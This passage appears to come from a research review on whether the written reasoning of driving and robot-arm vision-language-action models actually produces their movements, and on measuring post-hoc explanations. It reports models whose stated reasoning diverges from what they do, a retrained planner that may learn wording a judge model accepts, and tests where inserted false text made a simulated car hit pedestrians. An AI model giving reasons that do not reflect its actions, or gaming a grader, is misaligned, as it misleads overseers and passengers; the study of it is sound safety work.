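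A controller can also drive well without writing anything. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a driving policy with 68 million parameters, compared with about ten billion for the first Alpamayo releases. The policy takes camera images and the car's speed and outputs a path, without any reasoning text, and it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. Its training data included about seven hours of scenes made for that simulator, which may have helped. Text did help in comparisons within a single model, and this result doesn't contradict them, but it means that good driving isn't evidence of good written reasoning.

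### The cost in time

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which delays decisions that a moving car needs quickly. On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 29 milliseconds to produce a path without reasoning and 99 with it. It spent the extra 70 milliseconds writing 40 tokens, or perhaps 30 words. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about a metre in that time. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes 78.5% of the released model's running time to writing tokens.

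At this rate, a fuller explanation of 200 tokens would take 350 milliseconds, well over the limit of about 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives for real-time driving. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to keep traces short, even if passengers might want more detail.

Writing out its reasoning also slows DeepThinkVLA. With its full trace, the model took 1.4 times as long as the older model it was based on. When the researchers replaced the text with placeholders, it took only 0.175 times as long as the older model, so writing the text multiplied the time per decision by eight.

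Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by writing a reasoning trace only when one is needed. NVIDIA reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds between camera image and path on the computer intended for cars. Skipping the trace during routine driving is reasonable for control, but if a passenger asks about an odd movement on an ordinary stretch of road, there may be no trace for that moment. Any explanation would then have to come from a post-hoc method.

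### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Because text is slow and says little about the next movement, some researchers have replaced it with internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model computes before it acts. Wu, Matsushima and Ota's version works like this:

1. From the images and the instruction, the model computes a short series of vectors, each of which can draw on the earlier ones.
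2. A network converts them into codes and trains these to follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that they have a common format.
3. A decoder expands the codes, and the action stage uses the result for the whole planned movement.
4. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the demonstrated movement from the same codes. Its weights are a running average of the first copy's weights.

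All of this is imitation, with no reward for success. The researchers included the second copy because they wanted the vectors to be reusable, much as a written argument is useful to people other than its author. But this is an easy test of reusability because the two copies are nearly the same model. Passing it doesn't mean that a different robot model could use the vectors, let alone a person.

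The researchers tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task. The method's success rate averaged 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a strong VLA. When objects were in new positions, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, though most of that gain came from one of the four groups of tasks. On two real robots, success at subtasks improved by 40.4% and 26.3%. None of the models in the LIBERO-PRO tests wrote out its reasoning, so these results can't show that reasoning in vectors works better than reasoning in words.

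Nothing in this system turns the vectors back into words. The researchers plotted how the vectors change during a run, for pairs of instructions that start from the same scene. These plots can show that the controller treats two tasks differently, but not what a particular vector stands for.

Someone could train another network to translate the vectors into sentences, using labels like DeepThinkVLA's. But the vectors might differ between approaching a cup at 30 degrees and at 35, while the label for both is "reach for the cup", so the translation would lose a difference that matters for the movement. The network could also learn to recognise the scene from the vectors and produce the usual sentence for it, even if the action stage used the vectors for something else. Its sentences would be post-hoc explanations and would need the same testing, even though the network's input came from inside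 the controller.

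## Testing whether the stated reasoning produces the movement

A car is about to turn left at a junction where the arrow for its lane is yellow and the light for traffic going straight is green. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 writes that the car should accelerate because of the green light. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced this text with a correct sentence about stopping for the yellow arrow and kept the camera images the same. The model then planned to slow down instead of driving on, and the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six planned paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

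This is an intervention test. Researchers keep the observation o fixed, replace the reasoning trace z with another text z′, and compare the movements that follow:

π(a | z, o) and π(a | z′, o)

If the movements stay the same after the text is changed, the text had no effect in that scene. If they differ, the researchers still have to check that the difference fits the new text. For example, if a car swerves when its text mentions a yellow arrow, the text affects the car's movement but doesn't explain why it swerved.

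The comparison also has to control for randomness, because Alpamayo's path depends on random starting numbers as well as the text. Researchers have to reuse the same numbers or average over many runs. The act of replacing the text might also disturb the model. *VLADriveBench* tested for this by replacing each model's text with an identical copy, which changed the planned paths by no more than two millimetres.

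### Agreement without influence

Agreement between the text and the movement is easier to check, but it does not show that the text produces the movement. Suppose a model outputs "stop" at 95% of red lights, and its action stage brakes at 95% of them using only the images. If the errors are independent, text and movement agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, even though changing every "stop" to "drive on" would not affect the movement.

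ORION is a driving model that answers three questions about the scene before it plans a path. In the CARLA simulator, its text and its movement agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. The researchers then gave it other texts on an empty road with a green light. The table shows how each text changed the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds.

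| Text | Average change |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text, put back | 0.00 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |
| A text from a moment when ORION braked | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated 150 times per answer | −3.72 m |

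The text affects the path, but not through its meaning. Warnings about a pedestrian made ORION plan to go slightly farther, and in full simulated drives they raised its average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. Even the text from the moment of braking recommended keeping the same speed. ORION's text and movement usually agree because both respond to the same images. A passenger could therefore use the text to guess what the car will do, but not to learn why.

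Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car, partly because it often slowed early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking, which the program counted as a mismatch. But on the empty road, inserting a false sentence about a stationary car shortened its two-second path by 0.39 metres, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the sentence about the stationary car, Alpamayo was 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds.

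Text with this much influence can also cause accidents. The researchers placed an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a sentence saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. With its own text, it always stopped for both pedestrians. Even with the inserted sentence, it stopped for a car that filled the lane. The number of runs is small, and CARLA's images look unlike the real ones Alpamayo learned from, which probably makes it rely on text more than it would on a real road.

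Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They tested four models, including ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording:

effect of meaning = change in path with altered text − change in path with a paraphrase

If a contradictory text moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, only the 0.2-metre difference counts as an effect of meaning. The measured effects of meaning were small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. This is consistent with the results for Alpamayo 1.5, because a car without cameras has lost almost everything it needs to plan a path, and a real influence of text can look slight beside that. Together, the findings suggest that Alpamayo's text can shift a path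 that mostly depends on the images.

Manalu and colleagues also tested the causes that models gave for their actions. They erased the object a model named, such as a pedestrian, along with its shadow and reflections, then had the model write its reasoning and plan again. If the pedestrian was the reason for braking, the new reasoning should no longer mention one and the car should no longer brake. Overall, they judged the link between reasoning and behaviour to be weak.

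Disagreement between text and movement still matters to a passenger, whatever caused it. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded drives. When the text described a stop, the planned path kept going 37.9% of the time. Some of these paths may have led to a later stop, because each covers only 6.4 seconds and counted as stopping only if it ended below 0.5 metres per second.

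They also blurred the images and covered part of them. The path and the text both changed in 83.4% of cases, which they classify as faithful, and only the path changed in 14.3%. But rerunning the model on unaltered images with different random numbers had already changed the text in 88 of the 100 drives. Many of the changes in the "faithful" cases could therefore be due to chance.

### Five links between image and path

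Foutter and colleagues wanted to check more than whether the text names the right manoeuvre. They first tested whether text and driving improve together. For 200 recorded scenes, an annotator compared the text Alpamayo produced before and after reinforcement learning, and judged whether each text fitted the image. The researchers noted which version of the model produced a path closer to the human driver's.

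Sideways errors fell most reliably when the retrained model had the better text. But the paths also improved in scenes where neither text fitted the image, and in some where the earlier text was better. Better text can't explain those improvements. (They don't prove that the text has no influence, because training may have taught the action stage to carry out the same sentence more precisely.)

The researchers then had a planner write its reasoning in three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a meta-action. They check five links:

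- The description fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The meta-action follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the meta-action.
- The path also fits the justification.

If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a trace that passes the test might describe the tree and the empty lane beside it, give the blockage as the reason to move over, and name a lane change, which the path then makes. Comparing the path with both the meta-action and the justification catches paths that match the meta-action in name only. For example, if the justification is to give a cyclist plenty of room and the meta-action is "nudge left", a path that moves ten centimetres left matches the meta-action but gives the cyclist little extra room.

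To use the checks in training, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio. It is a small vision-language model that estimates the probability c that each link is consistent, and its part of the reward is the sum of the logarithms:

log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

With five probabilities of 0.9, the sum of their natural logarithms is −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, so a planner can't make up for one bad link with four good ones. The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany.

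| Reward in training | Traces that pass all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Closeness to the human path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio and closeness to the human path | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between Pinocchio's planner and the planners trained for similar reasoning and for close paths. The improvement came from the links between text and path. The planner trained on expert reasoning described the scene correctly more often (76.9% compared with 69.2%).

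Foutter and colleagues call these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a planner can pass all five and still compute its path directly from the images. They argue that the checks are necessary because, if each part of the trace produces the next and the meta-action alone produces the path, every link has to make sense.

This argument assumes that each step is sensible, which need not be true. On one empty road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When its text was replaced with a sentence about a clear road, it finished the route every time. Its own text would have failed the first check, even though that text was keeping the car stuck. The argument also requires the path to depend only on the meta-action, but a car that brakes for a line needs the images as well.

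In a further test, the researchers used an image model to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. Pinocchio's planner responded properly in both its text and its path, and gave the hazard as its reason, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement therefore rests on five scenes compared with three, which is far too few to establish a difference.

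The path of Pinocchio's planner responded to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), compared with 15.4% of scenes for Alpamayo's path. In 16 of those 21 scenes, the planner's text did not properly explain the response, even though the planner had been trained for consistency.

### Correcting the text as the model writes it

If a trace influences the movement, correcting a mistake in it should improve the movement. Karnik and colleagues tested this on two policies with continuous actions, Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. They did not change either policy's weights.

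They trained a separate model, TRUST, to estimate from the images and the words so far whether the finished trace will be correct. When the estimate drops below a threshold, TRUST scores the ten likeliest next tokens and changes their probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The score is the estimated log-odds of a correct trace, and β was 15 for driving. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.7 and "yellow" 0.3, and "yellow" scores 0.2 higher. The higher score multiplies the odds of "yellow" by exp(15 × 0.2), or about 20, which raises its probability to about 0.9.

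TRUST raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0% in a set of 730 new driving traces, repairing about three quarters of the wrong ones and spoiling 5.6% of the right ones. The researchers then let the car drive through 888 simulated clips. In 300 hard clips, where the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, collisions fell from 46 to 32.

Collisions over all 888 clips fell only from 144 to 136, and on the easier clips they rose from 98 to 104. The hard clips were also chosen by how badly the uncorrected car did, so any second attempt would tend to do better on them. But a simpler method, which wrote four traces and used the one TRUST rated best, left collisions on the hard clips unchanged at 46, so luck on a second attempt is unlikely to explain the whole reduction on those clips.

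To test whether the car's movement matched its text, the researchers searched the hard clips for words such as "stop" and "yield" and measured the car's speed over the following second. With TRUST, the number of braking statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of statements, though the speed lost per statement also rose by about a quarter. A car can brake after such a statement only because the same red light prompted both. The comparison with and without TRUST is stronger evidence, because the policy and the clips were the same and only the method of writing the text differed.

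TRUST raised accuracy from 69.3% to 90.2% for DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for its choice of action. These corrections changed the robot arm's behavior. Over 1,509 attempts at household tasks with altered lighting, textures and objects, they turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

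Karnik and colleagues also measured how the gripper's fingers moved after each stated intention to grasp or release. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise moved less than two millimetres. With TRUST, they moved as stated 14.0% of the time and the opposite way 10.4% of the time.

These figures probably make the text look worse than it is. Each measurement covers only the next ten steps, and an arm that is about to pick up some cream cheese may need all ten to reach it. An arm that is already holding the cheese has no reason to move its fingers either. Stated releases are harder to excuse, because the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. (If the keyword search counted "open the drawer" as a release, some of those closings were correct, since the hand has to grip the handle.)

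The most direct test replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text in the same 100 episodes. The model succeeded in 86 episodes with its own text, 89 with correct text, 91 with the stated action reversed, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. No difference is statistically significant, but the arm should have failed far more often if it had carried out the reversed instructions. The replacements did change the gripper's commands in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited stretches, but these changes had no clear relation to what the new text meant.

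### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

When a policy doesn't reliably follow its own text, a program can select movements that match the text. Wu, Li and colleagues tried this in *Do What You Say* (2025) with a robot policy that writes a plan, such as picking up the soup, and then outputs continuous arm movements. On familiar tasks, its plans were always right in one set of tests, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the policy might plan to pick up the soup, but the arm would take the cream cheese.

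The method samples ten sequences of movements for each plan and simulates where each would lead. GPT-4o then compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. If each sequence has a 30% chance of fitting the plan, the chance that at least one of ten fits is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If each has only a 2% chance, that figure falls to 18%, so the method does little to help a policy that almost never makes the right movement.

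Success on new combinations of familiar tasks rose by up to 15% over earlier methods. With a different background and camera angle, the robot succeeded in 45% of attempts, over 17% more than the next-best method. The experiments used copies of the simulator to predict outcomes exactly, but a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would introduce errors. GPT-4o also misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object, and made mistakes when something blocked the view.

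Selection lets the plan influence the movement even if the policy ignores it. If someone changes "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o will reject the movements that end with soup in the gripper. "It picked up the soup because that was the plan" is then a fair description of the whole system, but it doesn't explain why the arm took one route to the soup rather than another. Selection also makes the robot carry out a wrong plan more reliably.

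### Why the systems differ

One likely reason why text influences movement more in Alpamayo 1.5 than in DeepThinkVLA is that only Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with a reward for agreement between text and movement. The released version of Alpamayo-R1, which had no reinforcement learning, supports this explanation. False sentences about a pedestrian and a stationary car shortened its path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres, compared with 0.35 and 0.39 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data than Alpamayo-R1, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

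Whether the stated reasoning affects the movement also depends on the task. In many of DeepThinkVLA's tasks, the instruction and images already determine what the arm should do. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that changing DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text can change what the robot does when language alone sets the goal. Similarly, Alpamayo 1.5's text could override visual evidence of a pedestrian at the kerb but not of a car filling the lane.

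Continuous actions may further weaken the connection between stated reasoning and movement. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave wrong reasoning to driving models of the same design. When the output was a navigation command, such as a direction to take, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 11.8 out of 100. When it was a path of waypoints, the average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Text that recommends turning left almost contains the command, so the model can copy it, but the text doesn't contain the coordinates of a path.

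(The two scores aren't on the same scale, and the second measures distance from the correct path, not how far the path moved. Still, reversing only the directional words had a similarly lopsided effect: accuracy fell to 16.8, while the path error rose to just 1.88 metres.)

The same researchers also trained models to act first and write the explanation afterwards. This slightly improved performance on both driving tasks and raised a robot arm's success rate from 67.1% to 69.2%. The arm's success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, so learning to write explanations seems to help even when they come too late to affect the movement. An explanation written after the action might still describe its cause correctly.

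Removing the text altogether is a poor way to compare systems, and replacing it with fluent text that has the wrong content is a better test. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), a small robot policy failed every task without its reasoning, whereas DeepThinkVLA did as well as before. The small policy may depend heavily on what its text means, but a policy that always had text before its actions in training may also fail because the input has an unfamiliar form, just as ORION reacted to a string of repeated words.

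### Language models as judges

A simulator measures collisions, speeds and finger widths, but in most of these studies a language model judges whether a text is correct. How far to trust that judgment depends on what the model has to decide. *VLADriveBench* gave three models the true position of each hazard and had them label what a text claimed, such as whether it mentioned the pedestrian. Their majority vote matched a person's labels almost perfectly on 200 samples.

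In Karnik and colleagues' harder task, Claude Opus 5 had to decide from the images whether a trace described the scene correctly and chose a suitable action. Claude also labelled the examples that TRUST learned from, so TRUST may have learned some of Claude's mistakes. When GPT-5.6 Sol marked 100 of the driving scenes, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, a somewhat smaller gain than under Claude's marks. TRUST also caught 71% of the traces that GPT-5.6 Sol marked wrong, compared with 86% of those Claude marked wrong. The improvement is probably real, but the "90% correct" figure depends partly on which model does the marking.

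Foutter and colleagues relied even more on a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio, marked the final traces, added the hazards to the edited scenes and judged the responses to them. Four people labelled 100 traces as a check, and Gemini's judgements matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Those traces predate the training with Pinocchio's reward. The retrained planner may since have learned wording that Gemini accepts and a person would reject, which could account for some of its four-point lead.

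## Measuring whether explanations are accurate and help people

Researchers can replace the text that Alpamayo 1.5 writes and see whether the car's path changes. This test doesn't work for a post-hoc explanation, because the controller never receives the explanation. Researchers can instead compare the explanation with the controller's behaviour, or test what people can do after reading it.

One measure of accuracy is agreement, or how often the controller does what the explanation implies. Agreement needs to be reported with coverage, the share of situations the explanation applies to. For example, the explanation "The car pushes right when it is within 0.1 of the flag" may match the controller's actions every time but apply to only a few steps of each run.

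For readers, the closest equivalent to agreement is predictive gain:

predictive gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict the car's next push correctly in 10 of 20 cases without an explanation and in 16 of 20 with one, the gain is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The subtraction matters because some behaviour is easy to predict without an explanation. If people score 94% just by watching the car, a score of 95% with an explanation is a gain of only 0.01. The gain can also be negative if an explanation leads people to abandon correct guesses.

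Preference and trust are easier to measure because a questionnaire is enough, but people can prefer or trust an explanation that is false. Most participants in SySLLM's study preferred written summaries to video clips, although the summaries made them no better at recognising the agent.

### Running an explanation as a controller

A reader who learns that an agent pushes left "when velocity is low" will expect a push to the left whenever velocity is low. Terra and colleagues take that expectation literally and turn their explanations back into rules that can control the agent:

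1. For each action, the program lists the conditions in its explanation.
2. It gives each condition a weight, which is the share of recorded steps under that condition in which the agent took the action.
3. In a new state, it adds up the weights of the matching conditions for each action and takes the action with the highest total.
4. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one.

Suppose the car is "left of the floor, rolling left, slow" in 100 recorded steps, and the agent pushes left in 80 of them and right in 20. The condition then has weights of 0.8 for pushing left and 0.2 for pushing right, so the action under the rules is to push left.

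The researchers count the conditions in an explanation, count how many of those appear under more than one action, and measure the share of recorded states that no condition covers. They assess fidelity by comparing the rules' actions with the agent's. They also let the rules control the agent in ten new runs and record the reward.

Counting matching actions is not enough to measure fidelity. In Mountain Car with two levels per feature, the rules matched 87.9% of the agent's actions, but their recall was only 62.7%. Recall is the share of the agent's uses of an action that the rules reproduce, apparently averaged here over the three actions. A likely reason for the gap is that the agent seldom coasts. Rules that never coast could still match most steps, but their average recall couldn't exceed 67%. With five levels per feature, both figures were 91.6%. The F1 score, which the researchers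 use most, also penalises rules that choose an action too often.

In Mountain Car, the car reached the flag in at least some runs when it followed the rules. With five levels, a run took 69% of the time limit on average, and adjusting the thresholds reduced this to 63%. The rules did much worse in the other two open environments. In CartPole, two-level rules matched 73% of the agent's actions but earned about 17% of the best score. A falling pole leaves little time to recover from a mismatch, and if mismatches are independent, the chance of ten matching actions in a row is 0.73¹⁰, or 4%. In Lunar Lander, which has four actions, two-level rules matched about 41% of the agent's actions and had a negative average score.

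When the program kept every recorded description instead of the most common 70%, the share of states the rules didn't cover fell from 3.7% to zero, but the rules became less accurate, with F1 falling from 54 to 43.

In the telecom case, where the agent tilts antennas, the researchers could also compare the rules' reward with the original agent's.

| Controller | Conditions | Duplicates | Uncovered states | F1 | Reward |
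|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 17.0 | 0 | 0% | 60.2 | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels, adjusted to reduce duplicates | 16.8 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 59.3 | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted to raise F1 | 20.0 | 0 | 2.9% | 70.7 | 10.10 |
| New method, six levels, no adjustment | 21.4 | 0 | 3.0% | 69.5 | 9.94 |
| Original agent | | | | | 11.08 |

The rules with the lowest F1 earned the most reward, about 98% of the agent's, while the two sets that matched the agent most closely earned the least. The second row is therefore the better choice for replacing the network with readable rules, and the third for understanding what the network does, although it gets about one action in five wrong.

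These tests are easier than they look because the fidelity scores come from the same recordings that produced the explanations, and the ten runs in the open environments use the same random seeds as the first ten recorded runs. Also, when a condition appears under two actions, the program can look up which action was more common, but a reader with only the sentences may have to guess.

### When the action is a number

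All of these agents chose from named actions. When actions are continuous, mean squared error and the share of the policy's reward can replace exact matches, as in Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' tests of ORCAID.

Checking a sentence takes an extra step because someone must first decide which actions its words cover. "Pushes hard to the left" might mean a push between −1 and −0.6. A program can then check how often the actual push falls in that range. It should also report the range's width, because "pushes somewhere between full left and full right" is always correct but gives the reader no information. In place of duplicates, the program can report how much the pushes vary under one condition.

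Predictive gain becomes a reduction in error:

predictive gain = average error without the explanation − average error with it

For example, people could watch a car approach a junction and mark where they expect it to stop. If they are off by 9 metres on average without an explanation and by 4 metres with one, the gain is 5 metres. The question has to be about a moment far enough ahead that people can't answer it by assuming the car will carry on as before.

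### What 29 people could predict

Zhang and colleagues measured predictive gain with 29 participants, mostly university students, in the search-and-rescue grid with discrete actions. Participants watched an animation of the medic or the engineer and predicted its next move. They then predicted it again after reading an explanation, which was one of four kinds:

- a language model's explanation based on a path through the decision tree
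- a language model's explanation based on raw state-action pairs
- the conditions on the path, put into words by a template
- an explanation by a human expert

According to the main text, path-based explanations raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold compared with no explanation. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the gain in accuracy depends on how accurate a person was to begin with. Quadrupling the odds would raise accuracy from 50% (odds of 1) to 80% (odds of 4), but from 80% to only 94%.

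However, the paper's appendix reports the same numbers for different comparisons. The table shows how many times higher the odds were with path explanations than with each alternative.

| Alternative | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Raw state-action pairs | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The appendix is probably right. Participants always made a prediction without an explanation first, so the comparison with no explanation has the most data and should have the smallest standard error, and the figure of 14.2 has the smallest. The main text's version also implies, oddly, that if people were right half the time with no explanation, reading a list of true conditions reduced their accuracy to about 18%. With the appendix's figures, path explanations would raise accuracy from 50% to about 93%, and the fourfold improvement would be over the template.

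The same figures give a rough idea of whether poor explanations did harm. Explanations based on raw pairs often named the wrong strategy. They would lower accuracy from 50% to 44% on the appendix's figures, or to 22% on the main text's. Neither comparison tests for harm directly, and the smaller drop could easily be chance. The misleading explanations apparently didn't help, but it is uncertain whether they left people worse off than no explanation.

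(Because the prediction without an explanation always came first, practice could have improved the later ones. But predictions made with the raw-pair explanations also came later and seem not to have improved, so practice is unlikely to account for the whole gain.)

Path explanations and the expert's explanations did not differ significantly in how well participants predicted the next move. That comparison rests on only 16 cases in which one type of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't, which is too few to show that the two types are equally good. When asked directly, participants clearly preferred the expert's explanations.

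### Accepting a reason that doesn't fit

Participants also compared explanations in pairs. They preferred the path explanations to the template's lists, but did not significantly prefer them to the misleading explanations based on raw pairs. They had evidence to judge the explanations by, because the animations in this task included the agent's later moves. The instructions even gave an example: if the explanation is that the medic is going to rescue a victim, but the medic then walks past the victim, the reasoning is wrong.

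In interviews, some participants acknowledged that a raw-pair explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, yet they liked it at least as much as the accurate one. They argued that it could be valid for another agent. They were judging whether the explanation gave a good reason for the move, not whether it gave this agent's actual reason.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The odds that a participant marked an explanation as containing an error were 1.6 times higher when it did contain one. This difference was not significant, and the standard error is so large that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. The study therefore does not establish whether people can spot hallucinations, but the lack of evidence that they can is still a good reason not to make readers responsible for catching errors.

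A reader who misses errors may over-rely on the machine, accepting its decisions when they are wrong. Terra and colleagues note that people tend to prefer text to graphics but that text can cause over-reliance. For the second point, they cite work by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) on an assistant that explains AI decisions in conversation.

An overall success rate can hide the problem. Suppose a person supervises a car that makes the right choice in 80 of 100 situations. Overruling the car ends well only when its choice is wrong.

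| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong choices accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Situations that end well | 80 | 80 |

The text raises trust and leaves the success rate unchanged, but the supervisor now accepts 18 wrong choices instead of 10. If those choices are dangerous, the text has made the car less safe. To detect this, a study has to include enough situations in which the machine is wrong and report them separately. These situations aren't rare with driving models. When Alpamayo-R1's text described a stop, the planned path didn't stop more than a third of the time. In those cases, a passenger who relaxed after reading the text would have been wrong to expect a stop.

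### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models grade explanations. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six models compare ORCAID's rules with decision trees and with Cubist's rules. Each model received a description of the task and two rule sets labelled A and B, with no performance figures. The researchers prompted it to act as a control expert, answer 15 questions with a score from 1 to 5 and a justification, and then choose the better set. Seven questions came from a published checklist for explanations, and the researchers wrote the other eight, which were about control.

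On Mountain Car, ORCAID's rules scored 4.3 and the tree scored 2.1, and all six judges chose ORCAID. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the judges split evenly between the two.

The scores have some problems. One question is whether an explanation stays the same when the situation changes slightly, which is hard to judge without running the rules. ORCAID's rules for HalfCheetah scored 2.6 when judged beside a tree and 3.5 beside Cubist's rules, although the points on the scale are supposed to have fixed meanings. If the rules were the same both times, their score depended partly on what they were compared with. The judges also graded sets of rules rather than sentences, and comparison with human judgement is left to future work.

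The search-and-rescue experiments provide some evidence on how a language model's rankings compare with people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank explanations after giving it a true explanation written by a program. For GPT-4's explanations of Rescue agents, it ranked the path version as the most correct in 50% of cases, the raw-pair version in 29%, and the version with no evidence in 21%. People showed no significant preference for the path version over raw pairs. GPT-4o's ranking would therefore have been a poor guide to what people liked, though it may still have been accurate, since GPT-4o had the true explanation and judged accuracy, while people judged helpfulness.

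Judges seem to be much more accurate when they have correct answers to check against. The judges that were given the location of each road hazard labelled driving text almost exactly as a person did. Belouadah and colleagues' judges had no such answers, and they did little better than if they had given every explanation the top score.

For small problems, a program can compute an exact answer key. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses a model checker, which goes through every state of an environment and calculates the highest possible chance of reaching the goal from that state, both overall and for each action. A program can then test a language model on which action is best in a state, which of two states is safer, or whether a group of states includes a dead end, and mark the answers automatically.

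The study tested three open-weight models in seven environments with a finite number of states and actions, focusing on difficult cases. Qwen3.5 answered 85% of questions correctly, Gemma 4 31B 70% and Gemma 3 1B 43%, compared with 51% for random guessing. But on a job-scheduling task, Qwen3.5 named the best action in only 25% of cases, less than the 30% expected from random guessing.

The averages are less precise than they appear. Random guessing about which state is safer scored exactly 100% in four of the environments, which would be almost impossible over 20 cases. Those scores must come from very few questions, yet they count as much as the others in the averages.

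Gross and Spieker test a model's knowledge of the best behaviour in an environment, not its ability to explain a particular policy. They consider this knowledge necessary for a faithful explanation, which is too strong, because a template can correctly print "it pushed left because it was rolling left" with no information about whether pushing left was wise. Knowledge of the best behaviour can even mislead an explainer when the policy is bad. The method is also hard to extend to continuous control, because dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 state numbers into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states, before counting torques.

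### Faithful enough for whom?

Zhang and colleagues concede that a post-hoc explanation may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful it must be depends on the purpose and the audience. People explain the behaviour of other people, pets and robots with rough mental models, which are useful for planning even when inaccurate.

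An inaccurate explanation can still be useful to someone who only needs to predict behaviour. Suppose a controller cuts a pump's voltage when the water in tank 3 is high, but the explanation wrongly names tank 1. The levels in the two tanks usually rise together. If both are high or neither is high 95% of the time, an operator who believes the explanation will correctly predict whether the controller cuts the voltage 95% of the time. Predictive gain measures what this operator needs, provided that the test cases resemble the situations the operator will face.

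If the sensor in tank 3 sticks at "high", the pump stays low while both tanks drain. An engineer who trusts the explanation will inspect the sensor in tank 1 and find nothing wrong. The 95% applies to normal operation, and faults tend to occur outside it.

In the search-and-rescue tests, GPT-4 sometimes predicted an agent's actions correctly but gave the wrong reasons for them. Some agents ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. With explanations based on raw pairs, GPT-4 correctly predicted these agents' next move 65% of the time, but the explanations identified the strategy in only 5% of cases. With path explanations, its predictions were correct 40% of the time, and the explanations identified the strategy in 80% of cases. With raw pairs, GPT-4 had detected the agents' north-south movement but not the reason for it. If explanations were judged by prediction alone, the raw-pair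 ones would rank higher, even though they rarely help someone find out why the agents walk past victims.

The path method skips any action on which the tree and the agent disagree, so it may also leave out the unusual actions that interest an engineer most.

Yet an inaccurate explanation can help find a fault if someone tests it on the controller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did this with Swimmer, which has continuous actions. Swimmer should be able to swim equally well in mirrored positions, so they took a rule from ORCAID, reversed the sign of a variable in its condition, and made the policy follow the altered rule wherever it applied. If the reward rose significantly over hundreds of episodes, the policy had been handling those positions badly.

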